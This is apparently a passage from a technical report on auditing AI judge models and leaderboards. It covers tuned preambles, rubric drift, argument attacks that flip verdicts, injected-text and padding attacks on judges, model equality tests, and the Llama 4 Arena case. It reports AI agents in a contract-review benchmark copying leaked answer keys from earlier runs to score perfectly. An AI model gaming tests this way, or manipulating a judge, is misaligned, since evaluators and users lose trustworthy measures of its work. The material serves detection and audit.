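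A script should insert the headings, because a language model asked to reformat the solution might also correct the arithmetic. The evaluator also needs to use many solutions and have each one graded several times, since single scores vary by a point or so. If the rubric rewards clarity, headings may deserve some credit, and the evaluator should decide how much before seeing the results.

The same design could test whether layout explains Command R7B's higher mathematics scores. If adding headings to its plain answers barely changed their scores, something else, such as extra steps, must have raised the scores of the answers written with tuned preambles. Removing the headings from those answers would be a second check.

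### Small edits to the rubric

Ding and colleagues showed that a rubric can pass a benchmark check and still drift on the questions it will be used to grade. The direct test is to run the old and new rubrics on the same labelled pairs from the target domain. If the two rubrics give different verdicts on 35% of pairs, about 35 labelled pairs would be enough to detect a 28-point loss, like the one in their clearest case, four times out of five. Detecting a 5-point loss equally reliably, with different verdicts on 20% of pairs, would take about 600.

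Rubric edits that sound like improvements can have drawbacks. In the clone study, the strict rubric cut Qwen2.5-32B's wrong choices from 35 to 16 in 204 comparisons but raised its ties from 1 to 67. The added ties give less information to a leaderboard that needs a winner, but a tie might be better than a wrong verdict in a safety review. The same wording barely affected Qwen3.8, so the evaluator has to repeat the test for each judge.

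### Arguing with the judge

Most benchmarks record only one verdict from the judge, but some systems allow an appeal or let judges debate, which gives someone a chance to change the verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge 100 pairs of answers and then continued the conversation. Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the losing answer changed 49% of verdicts, or 74% when the message claimed that experts disagreed with the verdict. Where human labels existed, 64% of the reversals moved away from the answer people preferred.

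The judges' confidence scores did not help identify fragile verdicts, because they were always at least 70 out of 100. Disagreement between the two judges was more useful, since 75% of verdicts later changed when the judges initially disagreed, compared with 43% when they agreed.

These challenges always opposed the judge's verdict. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the verdict, so about half the messages supported the verdict. The judge changed 19.4% of its verdicts, with no net movement towards the answer argued for. The figures imply that about 9% of verdicts moved towards that answer and 11% moved away.

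The judges therefore changed a verdict about as often when the message supported it as when the message opposed it, which looks more like a reaction to being questioned than like persuasion. By the same calculation, opposing messages succeeded about 18% of the time, far below the original 49%. The size of the effect is unsettled, and both judges are old models. An evaluator who allows appeals should still run both versions of the test, or send each appeal to a judge that has not seen the argument.

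### Known attacks, and a commercial judge

RobustJudge, the framework that produced the fifteen-attack comparison, also works as a test procedure:

1. Collect questions with reference answers. Have a weak model write a poor answer to each, and have people confirm that it is poor.
2. Record the judge's score for each poor answer.
3. Add an attack and score the answer again, or compare it with the reference answer in both orders.
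4. Subtract any measured change in the quality of the content.
5. Switch on a defence and repeat the attacks. Then grade clean answers with the defence on, to find out what it costs.

The last step showed that several common defences were ineffective. Without a defence, the attacks on translation judging succeeded about 60% of the time. Li and colleagues tried marking the boundaries of the response, repeating the judge's instructions after it, and warning the judge about manipulation. All three kept more than 92% of normal scoring behaviour, but none reduced the success of the attacks. Breaking the response into unusual fragments cut their success to 16.8%, but kept only 29.7% of normal scoring behaviour. An evaluator who tested the defences only against attacks would choose this one, even though it distorts the scores of honest answers.

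Researchers found the weakness in Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge without access to the model, its instructions or its defences. Optimising the flawed answer against the service's scores did not raise them consistently by itself, and the scores became erratic only when the researchers added irrelevant text of different lengths.

A sound judge's score for an answer should stay the same or fall as irrelevant text is added. Any customer could run this length test on a commercial judge, preferably with many answers, without knowing how the judge works.

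### Canary cases

A canary case tests the whole evaluation, including the security of the answer key. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. One of 47 contract-review cases required the AI agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. Some runs scored 47 out of 47, even though no honest analysis would produce that answer.

The agents had permission to read files, and they had found saved results from earlier runs that contained the expected answers, which they copied word for word. With no tools and no saved files, the same system scored 68.1%. Across six sets of cases, runs with access to the answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Wahi now recommends planting such a case and looking for leaks whenever a score is perfect.

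A pass on a canary can also mean that the judge is too lenient. To check, the evaluator can submit an obviously wrong answer to the same case. If the judge passes that too, the original pass is not evidence that anyone obtained the key.

Canaries do not detect manipulation of style, because neither copying the judge's vocabulary, as the optimiser did, nor adding a tuned preamble requires access to the answers. A system that recognised the canary could also deliberately fail it and cheat on the other questions, so the evaluator has to keep the canary secret and make it look like an ordinary question.

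### Unknown attacks and unproven exploitation

A clean result covers only the kind of input the evaluator tried. Finding zero preferences among 102 clones limits the likely rate of false preferences between clones, but not the success rate of a four-word phrase found by search or a template that nobody has written yet. Adding more known attacks broadens the test, but an attacker needs only one that it leaves out. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defence is running and design around it, so the attack success rates they report could be too low for a judge whose defences are public.

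The result also applies only to the setup that was tested. Usami and colleagues treat a new model, template, rubric, decoding setting, output parser or serving system as a new judge. Even the same judge can behave differently on new material. gpt-oss-120B made no false choices among 96 pairs of identical programs under the neutral rubric, but made two among the 102 pairs of identical answers. A commercial provider may update a model without changing its name, so an evaluator who relies on a commercial model should rerun a short set of tests with every batch.

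Finding a weakness in the judge does not show that a submission exploited it. Suppose a judge adds a point for headings, and two models use headings in every answer. One developer asked for headings because customers like them, and the other tuned a preamble to raise the judge's scores. Both models gain the point, and no test of the judge can show which developer was targeting it.

The evaluator can still correct the comparison by removing headings from every submission and grading them all again. If the suspected model keeps its lead, the headings did not cause it. If it loses the lead, the original ranking was unreliable, whatever the developer intended.

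## Auditing prompts, configurations and logs

To find out whether a developer tuned a preamble for a particular judge, an auditor has to look at how the developer and the evaluator produced the scores.

### What each level of access reveals

Some auditors receive only the responses. Others can also send questions to the submitted system, read every prompt and log, or run the model's weights with their own preamble.

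| Access | Edited response | Tuned preamble | Reworded rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses only | Crude edits, such as a universal phrase | Weak signs, pooled over many answers | Nothing |
| Queries to the system | Answers that the system does not produce itself | A preamble missing from the public version | Nothing |
| All prompts and logs | Any edit, if the log includes the raw output | The preamble's text and history | Every version, if the evaluator kept them |
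| Weights, run by the auditor | Nothing to find, since the auditor's new answers are unedited | The preamble's effect, if the auditor also has its text | Nothing |

More access to the model does not help with the rubric, which belongs to the evaluator.

### Testing whether two systems are the same

An auditor with query access can check whether the public version of a model is the one that was evaluated. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares distributions of answers rather than single answers. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, from a trusted reference copy and from the interface under audit, then tests whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

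The test uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from P, y and y′ are two from Q, and k measures how similar two answers are. *DiFR* (2025) describes a version that compares texts position by position, using characters or tokens.

Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and the interface answers "yes" 50% of the time, and let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two reference answers match 82% of the time, two interface answers match 50% of the time, and a reference answer matches an interface answer 50% of the time. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. It would be zero for identical systems, apart from sampling noise.

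This test needs only text from both systems. *DiFR* also describes a rank-based test, but the auditor must run the reference model locally and read its word probabilities. The rank-based test typically uses 100 local answers for each answer from the interface.

A significant difference does not show what changed. It could be the weights, the preamble or a sampling setting. A developer can pass the test by shipping the tuned preamble with the product, or by recognising the auditor's queries and routing them to the right model.

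### Why reading the preamble is not enough

Examples published by Alazraki and colleagues show how little an auditor can learn from a preamble's wording. In one MT-Bench task, the model must write a short email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. The Command R preamble contains sensible advice on structure, tone and content, and ends with a reminder to proofread. The Command R7B preamble starts in a similar way but strays into studying the supervisor's publications and checking for conflicts of interest.

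The preambles written without access to the question are even more ordinary. For example, an honest developer could have written the one that instructs Command R to read the question carefully, identify the key terms, use examples and show its reasoning.

The Llama preambles look very different. For the email question, the writer kept repeating a half-finished sentence about "a specific example", with an unfilled bracketed placeholder. Another Llama preamble is a long run of meaningless lowercase letters. Even so, both kinds of preamble raised Llama's average score.

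An auditor who rejected strange wording would therefore stop the preambles with the smallest gains and approve those with the largest.

Records of how the developer developed the preamble are better evidence. Training a preamble writer took up to 128,000 calls to the judge, which would appear in a bill or an access log. Developers also use judge models for ordinary testing, so the calls alone would not prove an attempt to cheat, but they would justify a closer look.

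### Running the model with and without the preamble

In a stronger test, the auditor runs the same model on the same questions with and without the preamble. The same judge scores both sets of answers, and blind raters or an answer key provide a separate measure of quality. If the preamble raises the judge's score but not the separate measure, it has inflated the score, as happened with Command R7B.

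It helps to add a third set of answers, generated with a plain preamble that the auditor writes, because some models do badly with no instructions and almost any sensible preamble would improve them. The numbers below are invented.

| Preamble | Judge's score | Blind human rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Auditor's plain preamble | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Developer's tuned preamble | 8.0 | 6.5 |

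Here the plain preamble raises both the judge's score and the human rating by 0.3 points. The tuned preamble raises the judge's score by a further 0.4 points but doesn't change the human rating. Without the middle row, the auditor would credit the tuned preamble with the 0.3-point improvement that any clear instructions would have brought.

The auditor should use new questions where possible, in case the developer fitted the preamble to the published ones. This is harder when a second model writes a fresh preamble for every question, because the auditor then needs access to that model as well as a log of the old preambles.

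Removing the preamble also does not remove preferences that training has built into the weights. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, objected that Arena-Hard uses a judge model, not human labels. That is a fair criticism of the result as evidence about human votes, but the use of a judge model makes the experiment more relevant to LLM-based evaluation. Nobody has shown how much of the gain people would have noticed.

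### The Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena

The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, launched in April 2025. It quickly reached second place on LMArena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Testers then discovered that the model on the site was not the one Meta had released.

In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, did credit the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not expressly forbid customised models. But anyone who saw Maverick near the top of the table could easily have assumed that the ranking was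 for the downloadable model.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests. The Decoder (2025) described the answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Visitors to the site, rather than a judge model, cast the votes, and they did prefer the customised model's answers. The score was misleading because readers attached it to a different model. An equality test would have exposed the mismatch whether Meta had changed the weights or only the preamble.

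The site is now called Arena and has stricter rules. Its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a provider that offers a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the pre-release and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be re-evaluated.

The policy does not specify whether "identical" includes the preamble. For models that are already public, it states that the provider "may choose a system prompt for configuration", but it does not require that customers get the same one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version of the policy, omits that sentence and does not state whether providers may still choose a prompt. A provider could therefore truthfully confirm that the weights are identical while the tested and released systems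 run under different instructions.

An older rule, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, went further in one respect by requiring third-party services to disclose the models they used and to keep the system unchanged while it was on the leaderboard. A service that used a second model to write preambles would probably have had to name that model.

Arena could check providers' confirmations itself, since it has the early version's answers and could send the same prompts to the public version. Neither version of the policy mentions such a test.

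### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and LMArena's reply

Singh and colleagues argued that the advantage some companies gained from private testing extended well beyond the Maverick case. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. A provider could see how each variant scored and publish only the best.

As with choosing among several judge's prompts, the best score is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. If β̂ₖ is the estimated rating of variant k, then

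E[ max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N) ] > E[β̂ₖ]

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. The paper's simulation figures conflict, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

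Singh's team also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. Each margin is about 20 points, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance. But a provider can exploit chance differences by publishing only its best result. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high on average. More votes would narrow the margins and shrink this bias, so the two sides may disagree partly because they are assuming different numbers of votes.

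Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and the gap is probably due in part to a real difference in appeal. LMArena considers helping providers find their best model a benefit of private testing, which is reasonable if the provider then releases that version.

Both sides had interests at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

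The April 2026 policy adopts some of the paper's ideas. Arena keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. Arena did not adopt the proposal to publish every private score. Providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, so outsiders cannot see how many attempts came before a published score.

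### Controls on changes to the rubric

Evaluators can hide their choices too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that conceal some or all of their evaluation pipeline. If an evaluator does not publish its rubric, outsiders cannot check whether the rubric has drifted, so safeguards have to operate inside the organisation.

One safeguard is to fix the rubric, judge model and scoring script before anyone sees the scores, and to give the combination a version number. Any later change creates a new version, and the evaluator regrades every submission under it.

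Another option is to give labelled answers from the target domain only to whoever approves a rubric, not to whoever edits it. The rubric attack by Ding and colleagues depends on the editor having these answers when the approver does not.

Ding's team also recommends auditing individual cases instead of relying on overall agreement. An auditor could read the pairs whose verdicts changed after an edit and check whether the new errors are all in the same direction.

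Wahi describes a system, PROCTOR, that divides the work of changing a prompt among separate AI agents. One diagnoses failures but may not suggest wording. Another drafts an edit but cannot run tests or apply it. A third reviews the draft. A coordinating agent runs fixed checks, applies approved edits and measures the results. For an edit e, the rule is:

apply e only if M(e) = 1 and T(e) = 1

keep e only if R(after) ≥ R(before)

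M(e) is 1 if the edit passes the mechanical checks, T(e) is 1 if the reviewer approves it, and R is the pass rate on the tuning cases. The reviewer cannot overrule a failed mechanical check.

Over about 50 rounds, the log recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six followed a fall in the pass rate, including one from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three of the other edits had told an agent to read files or run commands. The total overstates how well the system caught bad edits, because it includes the empty rubric, which the selection program had promoted. It also doesn't show how many bad edits the system missed.

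Wahi's best evidence that the improvements carried over to unseen cases comes from a set of 100 contracts. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases available for tuning and by 10.5 on the 19 held back. These similar gains are weaker evidence than they look, because 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and repeating a run could change the result by one case.

All the agents in PROCTOR also use models from one family, so they may share blind spots. A human team can divide the work the same way, with one person drafting the rubric, another checking it against the hidden labels and a third putting it into use.

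### What to record, and what official guidance asks

Yang and colleagues, who compared eight judges on four datasets, propose a minimal audit trail for any report that relies on a judge model.

| Risk | What to report |
|---|---|
| The sample changes unnoticed | Number of valid items, number of readable verdicts, treatment of ties |
| Unreadable verdicts distort the scores | Share of verdicts the script could read, and what it did with the rest |
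| Order or length affects verdicts | Results after swapping the answers and after adding padding |
| Members of a jury make the same errors | Correlation between their errors, as well as the number of judges |
| A debate between judges changes the result | Raw output, readability and verdict for every round |
| Chance looks like a real difference | Paired tests, correction for multiple tests, margins of error |

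The team had learned the value of such records from its own debate experiment, where missing logs left a large gain unexplained.

The list does not include the prompts, however, so it would not reveal a tuned preamble or a rubric that somebody chose for its results. An evaluator concerned about manipulation should also keep:

- the full text of every preamble and judge's prompt, with dates
- the candidate model's raw output alongside the text the judge received
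- every judge's prompt that the team tried and discarded, with the scores it produced

In official guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document changes to a rubric, and this request applies directly to the judge's prompt. But a record of the changes an evaluator adopted can still omit the alternatives it rejected.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is an example of such a record. On 12 October 2026, Arena began using a judge model instead of simple rules to decide when an AI agent had misused the command line. In the entry, Arena explains why the old rules made mistakes, warns that "many models have shifted", and promises recalculated past scores. But Arena changed the scoring formula at the same time, so readers cannot tell from the new ranking alone how much of the shift came from the judge. Arena does not name the judge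 model or print its prompt in the entry, though it refers readers to a separate technical page. In a less informative entry from July, Arena limits one model's scores on several leaderboards to votes cast since 1 July and gives no reason.

### Confidentiality and cost

Developers may have good reasons to keep a system prompt private, since it might reveal product plans or safety instructions that would be easier to evade once known. The test with and without the preamble avoids some of this problem, because an auditor can compare the results without reading the text. The developer only has to provide a way to switch the preamble off. If the weights are public, the auditor can use an equality test to check that the switch works.

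A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the preamble before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one character changes the code. If there is a dispute, the developer can show the preamble to an independent auditor, who recalculates the hash to confirm that the text is the same. Evaluators could do the same with their rubrics, since publishing the rubric itself in advance would give developers something to tune against.

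Logs of real conversations raise a separate privacy problem. Arena removes personal and sensitive information before sharing data and publishes only a fraction of what it collects.

Running a model twice costs much less than having people grade the answers, and few evaluators could afford enough human ratings for every submission. They could fully audit only the top entries, those with unexpectedly large gains, and a few others chosen at random so that no developer can count on avoiding an audit.
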